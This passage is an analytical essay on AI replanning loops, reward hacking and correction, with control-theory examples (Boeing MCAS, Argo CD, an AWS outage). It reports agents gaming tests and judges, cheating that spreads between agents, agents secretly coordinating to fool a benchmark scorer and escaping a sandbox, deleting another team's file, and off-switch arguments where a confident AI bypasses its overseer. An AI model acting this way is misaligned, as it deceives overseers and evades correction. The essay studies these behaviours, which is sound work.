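If auditors check one closure in ten and add 20 tickets to the count for each false closure they find, the average change per false closure is −1 + 2 = +1, so closing a ticket falsely raises the count on average. If they recognize only half of the false closures they check, the average change is zero and the audits no longer deter false closure.

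### From tweets to test suites

Reward hacking used to be mainly a concern about training, in which a model learns over many attempts to exploit its reward. Pan, Jones and colleagues showed in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) that it can also develop while a finished model is in use. In their best-known example, an LLM agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter reads its earlier tweets and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. The paper distinguishes output refinement, in which feedback leads the model to revise what it writes, from policy refinement, in which the model changes its general approach. Single-question tests would miss both because the harm builds up over several cycles.

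More recent systems have gamed AI judges in a similar way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) examines agents that improve themselves using scores from a judge model. One agent raised its score by matching the judge's phrasing, but its precision in finding defects did not change. Others found and copied the expected answers, scoring 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases. The same skill scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. The suite accidentally contained a case that no honest agent could pass, and the copying was discovered because these agents passed it. This was an unplanned version of Powers's test, since the faulty case should have lowered the score but the agents' actions kept it at 100%.

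*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of gap in 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and repeatedly run tests of individual features. The researchers hid a second set that combined these features as a real user would, and defined the gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Nearly every system passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks with under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks with over 25,000. In one case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests.

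Each agent worked inside an outer loop that repeatedly chose which version of the program to improve, much as a replanner does. Giving this loop more steps didn't reliably shrink the gap, and often made the worst cases worse. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. Many programs failed because features that worked separately didn't share data properly, and weaker models had larger gaps, which looks more like unfinished work than gaming. The result is much the same for a replanning system, because once the visible tests pass, it has no measured error left to correct.

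### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports an experiment on AI agents that is close to Powers's test. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents were told not to write code to suit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. The faulty test acts as a disturbance because it lowers the score of correct code without making the code worse. An agent that restores the score by returning the wrong answer is controlling the score.

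The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents and six commercial models, although about 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected, and 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Most of the increase came from one sentence in the instructions, under which submissions that passed the visible tests counted as accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated with that sentence in their instructions, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. The sentence gave agents a second possible target, getting a submission labeled accepted, in addition to writing correct code.

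Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| A line in the record states that an audit reversed the acceptance | Cheating falls from 96% to 68% |
| An AI reviewer rejects 171 of 172 cheats, but they stay in the record | 59 of the 172 agents that see them cheat |
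| An honest agent posts a warning in the team chat, and the record has no labels | 20% cheat |
| The same warning appears, but the record labels the cheat as accepted | 82% cheat |

Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission to cheat, and that they also learn from the record how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. The experiments support both ideas. Changing only the label reduced the cheating, but other agents can still learn the method from a rejected cheat.

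Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which nothing was labeled as accepted. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

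These results matter for replanning because a replanner uses a record of what worked. If one service in the support pipeline closes tickets unsolved and the log records the cycle as a success, the next plan may adopt the method for every service. Replacing the agents limits the damage somewhat. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This favors Drexler's short-lived services, as long as the notes don't present the cheat as an accepted solution.

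The experiments also bear on whether the goal comes from the model or the loop. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Different models controlled different things when given the same problems and the same kind of record. But one sentence or label from the surrounding software changed what GPT-5.6-luna controlled. I would not read much into the ranking of models, because Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were also programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

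### How often current agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

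| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), so small differences in this table mean little. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, and it shows that a company's choice of model strongly affects how its loop will reach a target. Even a low rate matters in a pipeline that runs every hour. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cycles, it would cheat about once every five days, and Vaid's results suggest that an accepted cheat could make the next one more likely.

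Other evidence confirms that the problem is widespread but measures it less carefully. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, 87 of which its AI classifier labeled as metric spoofing. Nobody has verified these reports, and users don't report every incident, so the counts don't show how often agents misbehave.

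The most serious case occurred during an evaluation in July 2026. As Faisal describes it, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive a cybersecurity benchmark's automatic scorer. Agents in the same benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The benchmark was meant to measure skill at a set of security exercises, but the agents tried to get the score by other means.

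### Independent monitors and outcome audits

Defenders of replanning systems can answer that these problems call for better measurement. If monitors are independent of the services that do the work, and auditors check real outcomes, a loop that pursues its measurement will also pursue the outcome. Drexler's design, with its separate critics and monitors, depends on a similar assumption.

Some good evidence supports the defense. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files, and found that an AI judge detected unambiguous cheating very well. Hidden tests added little to the judge. They were a random sample of up to 30% of each problem's original cases, so they presumably caught much the same cheats. SpecBench's hidden tests revealed far more because they checked combinations that the visible tests left out.

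*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a more encouraging case, in which a system repeatedly rewrote an agent's software and selected new versions by a numerical grade. This could easily have favored versions that inflated their grades. The system used one signal to guide each agent's work and a separate one to select between versions, and on a different family of tasks, later versions cheated less than earlier ones. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused the improvement, so separating the signals may not fully explain it.

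An AI auditor can also be less reliable than it seems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that researchers tuned on 15 directories of code until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. Agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories because the judge had overfitted its small test set, much as the agents had done with theirs.

Who receives the audit's results matters as much as whether they are accurate. If only the planner receives them, they become another measurement that the pipeline can learn to satisfy, perhaps by solving only the kinds of tickets that auditors tend to check. If they also go to a manager who can change the target, slow the loop down or remove a bad method from its records, the manager fills the missing top level of Powers's hierarchy. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep many cheats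 from being recorded as successes. A support company could do the same by keeping tickets in the count until a sample of customers has confirmed that the fixes work.

### Which goal the test reveals

Powers's test identifies the quantity that a loop keeps steady, which is the most useful meaning of "the loop's goal" for predicting what the loop will do. For the original pipeline, that quantity is the count. The test doesn't show where the goal came from. The company's staff chose the count, so a pipeline can falsely close tickets even if no model in it formed a goal of its own.

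Powers advised using gentle disturbances to avoid overwhelming the system's ability to control. For an AI pipeline, gentle disturbances alone could be misleading. If k = 0.5 and the pipeline can solve 20 extra tickets per cycle, it solves all of 40 reopened tickets, as it would if it controlled the customers' problems. With 100 reopened tickets, it falsely closes 35 of them. An engineer who tested only 40 would wrongly conclude that the loop pursued the outcome.

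She should therefore increase the disturbance until honest work is no longer the easiest response, and give the pipeline a shortcut that she can monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses this method for coding agents by planting detectable shortcuts in ordinary tasks. It also varies how much the prompt tells an agent about the shortcut, to test whether a warning prevents exploits that the warning doesn't mention. In the support pipeline, the shortcut could be a button that archives tickets without a reply. If the replanner doesn't use the button and reports that it will miss the target, it is letting the count move off target to protect something else, and she can use further disturbances to find out what that is.

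## Whether the loop works against human corrections

When the manager reopens tickets that the services closed too soon, she means to correct the pipeline. But the counting service reports only that more tickets are open, so the planner responds as it would if a faulty product update had caused the increase. A feedback loop cancels a correction that changes the controlled variable, as it would any other disturbance, but carries out a correction that changes the reference.

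Eslami and Yu's mathematical model separates these two routes. Disturbances act on the physical system, while messages from people reach the controller as an "interaction signal" that can change its goal. Reopening a ticket is a message from a person, but it reaches the controller the way a disturbance does.

### Reopening tickets and moving the target

Suppose the services wrongly close 40 tickets every cycle and the manager reopens them. The backlog rule gains one term:

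e(next) = (1 − k) × e + 40

The excess settles where the extra closures equal the extra tickets, as it did after the faulty update. This happens at e = 40/k, which is 80 tickets when k = 0.5 and 50 when k = 0.8.

Many industrial controllers also use integral action, which responds to the error accumulated over time. Suppose the pipeline closes S tickets per cycle in addition to the usual half of the excess, and S rises by a tenth of the excess every cycle. S keeps rising as long as there is any excess, so the backlog can settle only when the excess is zero and S has reached 40. Starting from 200 tickets, the excess climbs to about 66 in the third cycle and falls back to near zero by the twelfth.

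| Rule | Final backlog if she reopens 40 tickets every cycle | Final backlog if she moves the target to 240 instead |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 280 | 240 |
| k = 0.8 | 250 | 240 |
| k = 0.5 with integral action | 200 | 240 |

Once the pipeline settles, it closes 40 extra tickets per cycle under all three rules, as fast as the manager reopens them. Rules with better control leave less of her correction in the backlog.

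By contrast, a higher gain makes a change of target take effect faster. With k = 0.5, a new target of 240 moves the backlog from 200 to 220, 230 and then 235 over three cycles. With k = 0.8, the backlog moves to 232, 238 and then almost 240.

An AI orchestrator can produce the effect of integral action without using the formula. If its forecasting service learns that 40 tickets reappear every cycle, it will add them to the expected arrivals, and the excess backlog will fall to zero. An LLM replanner does roughly the same thing when it schedules more closures after reading that the backlog has been too high for four weeks.

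The manager wanted the services to stop closing unsolved tickets, not to keep 240 open. The planner's formula has no term for whether a ticket is solved, so raising the target leaves 40 more tickets open without affecting which ones. She would do better to change the rule for closing a ticket, or to move reopened tickets to a queue that the pipeline neither counts nor closes.

### The automatic trim on the Boeing 737 MAX

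An automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX that acted again after pilots had countered it contributed to two crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS tilts a movable surface on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is too high. According to a 2020 review by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, pilots could override the original version with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset the software. If the sensor still reported a high angle five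 seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The design assumed that pilots would keep trimming until the aircraft was fully back in balance. Each new command moved the tail surface farther, regardless of its current position. If each command moved the surface 2.5 degrees and the pilots reversed only 2, four rounds would leave it 2 degrees farther in the nose-down direction.

On both flights, a single faulty sensor kept reporting a high angle of attack, whatever the pilots did. MCAS acted on this false reading, and the countdown to its next command started when the pilots released the switches. It was not detecting and cancelling their corrections, unlike the support pipeline, which does this with reopened tickets. The trade publication AirInsight counts 26 activations on the Lion Air flight. For several minutes the captain countered most of them. After he handed over control, the first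 officer made shorter corrections, and in less than a minute the trim fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, close to the nose-down end of the scale.

The aircraft had cutout switches that disabled the trim motor. The previous crew to fly the Lion Air plane encountered the same fault, used the switches, and landed safely. The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew with no knowledge of the problem could handle it using existing procedures. It still ordered a revised procedure after the first crash, but the second crash followed four months later.

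An off switch is weak protection if people do not know which system to stop. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), the official report found that Boeing had expected crews to take no more than three seconds to deal with a malfunction in a system they did not know existed. Boeing's simulator tests had never included repeated activations of the system. The FAA later required that safe flight not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure.

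Boeing's redesign changed how MCAS responds to a correction:

- It compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and releasing the trim switches no longer resets it.
- If the pilots trim while it is acting, it pauses. It may resume afterward, but only up to the limit of the original command.
- It stops at a point where the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.
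- When the angle falls, it reverses only the movement it has made since the pilots' last input. This returns the tail surface to what the FAA calls the "new reference" position, which the pilots have set.

With the last change, a pilot's trim correction sets the position the system returns to, whereas in the old software it led to another nose-down command.

### Manual changes that deployment software reverses

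Software engineers face a less dangerous version of this problem. Many teams that use Kubernetes keep their declarations in Git, which stores every version of a file. These files are the reference, and a tool such as Argo CD makes the live system match them. If an engineer changes the number of web servers in the files from three to six, Argo CD can create three more automatically. If she makes the same change directly on the live system, Argo CD's response depends on its settings.

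Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* explains that a change to the live system does not trigger a correction by default. If a team turns on self-healing, Argo CD restores the version in Git, with a default delay of five seconds between attempts. It checks Git for new versions only every two to three minutes, so an engineer dealing with an outage may prefer to change the live system directly, but self-healing will reverse that change.

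A manual change may not last even when self-healing is off. If an application takes its declarations from several sources, a change to one of them can trigger an update that overwrites the manual change.

She can also pause automatic updates for a single application, but this has no effect if a higher-level program, the ApplicationSet controller, generates the application from a template, because the controller restores the template's settings. According to an older version of Argo CD's documentation page *Controlling Resource Modification*, the controller reversed manual edits immediately, "by design", and users could not exempt individual fields.

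An option added later lets a team list fields for the higher controller to ignore. If the list includes the update setting, the controller leaves the engineer's pause in place. Argo CD's *Controlling if/when the ApplicationSet controller modifies Application resources* gives pausing updates as one of the most common reasons to use this option. The team can also restrict the controller to creating applications, or use a dry-run mode that compares but changes nothing.

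The exemption does not always work. Suppose an application uses code from two repositories, and an engineer switches the first to a version with an emergency fix. If someone later changes the second repository's version, the controller replaces the whole list of sources and removes the fix, even though the team had exempted that field.

Once a field is exempt, the controller stops comparing it with the template, as the support pipeline would stop counting reopened tickets in a separate queue. The controller does not adopt the engineer's value as a new reference, so if that value later needs correcting, someone has to notice.

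### Safe interruptibility

MCAS and Argo CD respond to people according to rules that engineers wrote. A system that learns from experience could develop its own response to interruptions, such as avoiding them. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse, or 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Its average reward for going outside is:

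0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The robot learns to stay inside, even though its owners consider the work outside more important. An agent could learn to disable its off button in the same way.

Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption should temporarily replace the agent's policy instead of appearing as part of its task. When someone presses the button, the agent behaves according to this mixture:

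θ × interruption policy + (1 − θ) × the agent's own policy

Here θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. It starts below 1, so the agent still gets enough experience of situations where people interrupt it, and rises toward 1 over time. The agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as well as it would with no further interruptions.

Whether interruptions distort what an agent learns depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best action next, even if an interruption forces it to do something else. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, so each time a robot is shut down in the rain, its estimate of the value of going outside falls. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa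 is not. They fix Sarsa by updating its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

These proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. They also assume that its reward function is correct, which is a more serious limitation for the support pipeline. Suppose a learning planner gets its reward from the ticket count, and the manager interrupts it whenever it starts closing tickets in bulk. If the planner is safely interruptible, it will not learn to avoid her interruptions, but it also will not learn that bulk closing is wrong, so it will start again as soon as she lets it.

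Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions for later work. If people switch off an agent at two o'clock every morning, it should first leave its tasks in good order, but it cannot do this while acting as though no interruption will come. They suggest this may need a completely different solution.

The definition also covers only one learner. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) points out that agents can learn from one another's interruptions, and proposes an alternative definition for groups. In the support pipeline, a planner that nobody interrupts might learn that refund tickets stay open whenever the manager stops the refund service, and start sending those tickets to a service she isn't watching. In *Interruptibility* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the topic as a subproblem of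 corrigibility.

### The off-switch game

A safely interruptible agent learns nothing from being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) takes nearly the opposite approach and treats a person's decision to stop a machine as useful information about what that person wants.

In the game, a robot can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of zero, or let the human decide whether it should act. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good its proposed action is.

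Suppose a replanner estimates a 70% chance that a bulk closure would be worth 10 to the company and a 30% chance that it would cost 10. The expected value of acting immediately is:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

If the manager always judges correctly, she will allow a good closure and stop a bad one. The expected value of letting her decide is therefore:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The replanner does better by leaving the off switch working. If it were certain that the closure was good, both choices would be worth 10 and it would gain nothing by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally that a robot has an incentive to let the human switch it off if it is uncertain what the human wants and the human is somewhat rational.

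The example also shows why the human's judgment matters. If the manager makes the wrong decision a fraction q of the time, the value of letting her decide falls to:

0.7 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.3 × q × 10 = 7 − 10q

Letting her decide is better than acting immediately only if q is below 0.3. With equal gains and losses, the replanner should let her decide only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it becomes 95% confident, it will calculate that bypassing her is better whenever her error rate is above 5%. The system therefore has less incentive to accept correction as it grows more confident, even if its confidence is mistaken.

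*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game of incomplete information. Chance first determines the value of the action, which the human knows and the robot can only estimate. This makes the role of the robot's beliefs explicit, but the robot's objective is still to maximize the human's utility. A planner whose objective is a count of 200 tickets does not meet that condition. It may be uncertain how to reach 200, but it is not uncertain whether people want 200, so the argument gives it no reason to accept the manager's correction.

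### Whether a language model can recognize a correction

An LLM replanner can use the reason for a correction, which the pipeline's fixed formula cannot. Suppose the history of a reopened ticket includes the note "Reopened by support manager: customer still can't log in." The replanner could infer that the services are closing login tickets without solving them, and change the method. But it can do this only if the monitor passes on the ticket's history as well as the count.

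Even with the history, the correction may be ambiguous. A reopened ticket could mean that one customer still has a problem, that the services should stop using a particular method, or that the target of 200 is too low. Eslami and Yu's model has a term for ambiguity in messages from people, but they set it to zero and leave it for future work. Their stability analysis therefore doesn't cover cases where the replanner misinterprets a manager's correction.

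An explicit instruction may fail too. Some models that Menon and colleagues tested kept pursuing their old goal after the system prompt changed. Summaries of long tasks also often drop instructions about how to work, such as "Don't close login tickets without a reply." If the manager gives that instruction only in a conversation, the replanner may follow it for a day and then return to its old method after the next summary. She should put it in a file that the surrounding software adds to every prompt.

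The replanner also has to check who is giving a correction. If it obeys any text that resembles an instruction, a customer could redirect it by writing one in a ticket. Kubernetes records which program changed a field, and Argo CD can ignore differences made by a named program. An orchestrator could use a similar record to accept changes to its goal only from the manager's account.

The company could test its replanner by comparing two weeks with the same number of extra tickets. In the first week, a product fault adds 40 tickets per cycle. In the second, the manager reopens 40 wrongly closed tickets per cycle and gives her reasons. If the replanner makes the same plans in both weeks, it is treating her correction as a disturbance. If it stops using the method she objected to, or asks her whether to change the target, it has recognized her correction as an instruction. It might still not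 follow an instruction it recognizes, since researchers and developers have reported AI models acting against shutdown or monitoring.

### Plans for revising plans

Drexler addresses the problem of correction by making revision part of the plan. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that assessments of results should lead people to revise "both means and ends". In the support pipeline, reopened tickets would then prompt people to reconsider the target and the closing rule, as well as the next cycle's workload.

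Argo CD offers some support for his claim. Its designers expected the declarations in Git to change, and the tool follows a new version even when that version reverses everything in the last one. But this protects only corrections made in Git. If an engineer makes an emergency change on the live system, the software may undo it.

MCAS is a harder case for the claim because its original design did allow for correction. Pilots could override the software, but Boeing had specified that it would then issue another nose-down command. A procedure for accepting corrections can itself be faulty, so designers need to test what the system does after a correction as carefully as they test whether a person can make one.

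Drexler, however, has in mind people who review results and choose among new plans, not a flight-control program with a five-second timer. That kind of review eventually fixed MCAS, but only after two crashes. The speed of review also matters in the support pipeline. If the manager discovers the wrongly closed tickets just after Monday's review and reopens 40 a day, the pipeline can close another 200 tickets against her wishes before the next review.

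If the manager stops the work between reviews, the system also has to keep its other loops from undoing her decision. Suppose she stops the pipeline on Wednesday because the services are still closing unsolved tickets. On Friday, the automatic renewal service counts more than 200 open tickets and restarts the pipeline, in the same way that the ApplicationSet controller turns an application's updates back on. To prevent this, the company has to record her decision somewhere that the renewal service checks before it counts the tickets, and only she or someone with her authority should be able to remove that record.

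## Whether replanning settles, oscillates or escalates

A pipeline that accepts the manager's instructions can still make the backlog worse if it works from old information. Suppose each count takes a full cycle to reach the planner. The planner may keep closing extra tickets after the excess is gone, then hold back too long after the backlog has fallen too low. These swings may die out or grow, depending on the gain and the delay.

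### How delay turns correction into oscillation

Without delay, the backlog rule multiplies the excess by 1 − k every cycle. The excess shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, so the rule is stable for any k between 0 and 2. If k is between 1 and 2, the planner removes more than the whole excess, but each overshoot is smaller than the last. With k = 1.2, an excess of 20 tickets becomes −4, then 0.8.

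With one cycle of delay, the planner corrects the previous cycle's excess instead of the current one:

e(next) = e(now) − k × e(previous)

Suppose 20 unforecast tickets arrive when the backlog is at 200. The planner's latest report shows no excess, so the backlog stays at 220 for another cycle. The planner then removes 24 tickets, which brings the backlog down to 196. Its next report still shows 220, so it removes another 24, which leaves 172. Three cycles later the backlog is at 238, and three cycles after that it is at 149.

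| Gain (k) | Excess in later cycles, without delay | Excess in later cycles, with one cycle of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 20, 10, 0, −5, −5, −2.5, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20, 0, −20, −20, 0, 20, and so on forever |
| 1.2 | −4, 0.8, −0.2 | 20, −4, −28, −23, 10, 38, 26, −20, −51 |

To find the stable range, assume that the excess changes by the same factor z every cycle. The delayed rule then becomes:

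z² − z + k = 0

For k up to 0.25, both solutions are between 0 and 1, so the excess shrinks without overshooting. Above 0.25, the solutions are complex conjugates, so the excess oscillates. The product of the solutions is k, so each has a magnitude of √k, and the oscillations change in size by that factor every cycle. They die out only if k is below 1. One cycle of delay therefore cuts the stable range of k from 0–2 to 0–1.

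Longer delays lower the maximum stable gain further, to about 0.62 for two cycles and 0.45 for three. At its usual gain of 0.5, the pipeline is stable with a delay of two cycles but not three. With three, the swings would not die out, but they would eventually stop growing because the services can't close fewer than zero tickets.

Eslami and Yu add up the time that an AI orchestrator takes to compute an action, adapt its parameters, get an answer from a tool, switch strategies, rearrange its workflow and revise its goal. The total delay can be long even if each step is fairly quick.

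The planner can compensate for some delay by keeping a record of its orders. If the latest report shows an excess of 20 and the planner has already ordered 24 extra closures, it can estimate the current excess at −4 and order no more. This restores the wider stable range as long as the services carry out their orders and arrivals match the forecast. An LLM replanner that receives only the latest count can't make this correction.

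### Switching strategies too often

Replanning can also fail because the system changes its method too often, even if every method works. Suppose the pipeline has two strategies, each of which reduces the excess by 30% per cycle. Every switch raises the excess by half, because the services abandon unfinished replies and start again. If the planner switches every cycle, the excess changes by a factor of:

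0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05

The excess grows by 5% per cycle. If the planner switches every two cycles, the excess shrinks by a factor of 0.7 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.735 over those two cycles.

Eslami and Yu prove a general version for a controller that adjusts its parameters while switching between strategies. They use a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its target and equals zero only at the target. The system is stable if the average time between switches is longer than:

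ln(ν) / (γ − L × ρ)

- **ν (nu)** is the largest factor by which a switch can multiply the distance measure.
- **γ (gamma)** is the rate at which the measure shrinks while the strategy and parameters stay fixed.
- **ρ (rho)** is the fastest rate at which the parameters can change.
- **L** is how strongly parameter changes can slow the decline of the measure.

The logarithm gives the amount of steady shrinkage needed to cancel the jump at each switch. Faster adaptation makes the denominator smaller, so the system has to switch less often. The theorem applies only if the denominator is positive. Eslami and Yu point out that a replanner can cause instability by always choosing the strategy that looks best at the moment.

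They tested the formula on a simulated system with two strategies, each stable on its own. The formula predicted a limit of 1.30 seconds between switches when there was no adaptation or delay. They report an observed limit of about 1.2 seconds in the text but 1.35 in the caption of their stability map. Both figures are close to the prediction, but only 1.2 is consistent with a guarantee that covers everything above 1.30, so the simulation is a rough check of the formula.

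### A shared stability budget

Delay, adaptation and switching all use up the same margin. In Eslami and Yu's full theorem, γ must be greater than the combined cost of adapting parameters, revising objectives, waiting for information, switching strategies and rearranging the workflow. They simulated two combinations of settings:

| | Stable case | Unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of decline (γ) | 0.609 | 0.609 |
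| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Remaining budget | +0.217 | −4.662 |

In the stable case, the system switched every 4 seconds on average, with a delay of 0.03 seconds. In the unstable case, it switched every 0.4 seconds, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and much faster adaptation.

A positive budget guarantees stability if the theorem's assumptions hold, but a system with a negative budget may still settle. Eslami and Yu call the sign of the budget a reliable early indicator of instability, but two such different cases cannot establish that it is reliable.

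The theorem is also hard to apply to language models. An engineer can calculate γ for a motor, but nobody has a reliable way to bound how much harm an LLM's next change of plan could do. Eslami and Yu accept that the constants may be difficult to verify for such systems. Different services in an orchestrator may also control the delay, switching and adaptation, in which case no single service can check the whole budget. The theorem is more useful as design advice, such as making a slow orchestrator change its strategy less often.

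### How retries multiply

A system can also fail by using more and more resources. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $2 and succeeds 20% of the time. If C is the average cost of retrying until the task succeeds, then:

C = 2 + 0.8 × C

This gives C = $10. If the system stops after three attempts, it spends $4.88 on average and succeeds 49% of the time. But if the task is impossible, the cost of unlimited retries has no upper bound. A company therefore can't rely on the $10 average if some of its tasks are impossible, however rare they are.

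Retry limits multiply when one component calls another. Suppose an orchestrator tries a job three times, and each time the executor tries a service three times. The service tries a tool three times, and the tool tries a database three times. If the database is down, one request can produce:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls

At $2 per call, that is $162, although no component made more than three attempts at its own task.

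LLM agents also have to process more text with each successive call, because each call usually includes the record of earlier ones. If each call adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model processes 55,000 tokens in total over ten calls and about 5 million over 100 calls, which is about 92 times as much.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows how these problems can combine. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes conventional automation in which one component made plans and others carried them out.

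The planner regularly produced plans listing the network addresses through which customers reached DynamoDB, an AWS database. Three independent programs called Enactors applied the plans. Late on October 19, one Enactor fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, another Enactor had installed a much newer one. The older plan overwrote the newer one. The second Enactor then deleted the older plan because of its age, which left the database with no addresses. The automation couldn't repair the resulting inconsistency, so engineers repaired it by hand.

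Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., about two and a half hours after the failure began. But the system that managed Amazon's physical servers had lost its leases on many of them while the database was unavailable. It tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired before it could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse." Engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system at 4:14 a.m., and the system recovered by 5:28.

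The backlog then delayed the network settings for new servers. Health checks failed on servers whose settings had not arrived, then passed on a later attempt, so the load balancing system repeatedly removed working equipment and put it back. These changes overloaded the health checks, which led to further automatic removals. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removals, and connection errors subsided. The last effects of the main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the original fault was fixed.

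### Overload that outlasts its cause

Researchers call a failure metastable if it continues after its trigger has gone. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied 22 such failures at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of them. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the preceding decade were also metastable. The incident reports often lacked detail, so Huang and colleagues had to use judgment in classifying the failures.

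Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can process 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. A client program repeats any unanswered request every four steps, so 20 overdue requests produce five retries per step, enough to use up the spare capacity. The server could catch up after a short surge in demand, but after a longer one, retries filled the queue and the server spent its time answering copies of requests it had already answered. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes the same condition, in which useful work stays near zero long after demand returns to normal.

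Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that these failures come from components that each help stabilize the system when considered separately. The server works through its queue and the client retries lost requests, but each responds to problems in a way that makes the other's work harder. They also report a case at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers oscillated. Earlier definitions of metastable failure would have missed this case because they were based on overload.

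The researchers who introduced the concept, quoted in Brooker (2021), say the root cause is the loop that sustains the failure, because many different triggers can start the same failure. In the AWS case, removing the trigger did not end the server problem, and engineers had to break the loop by reducing the work.

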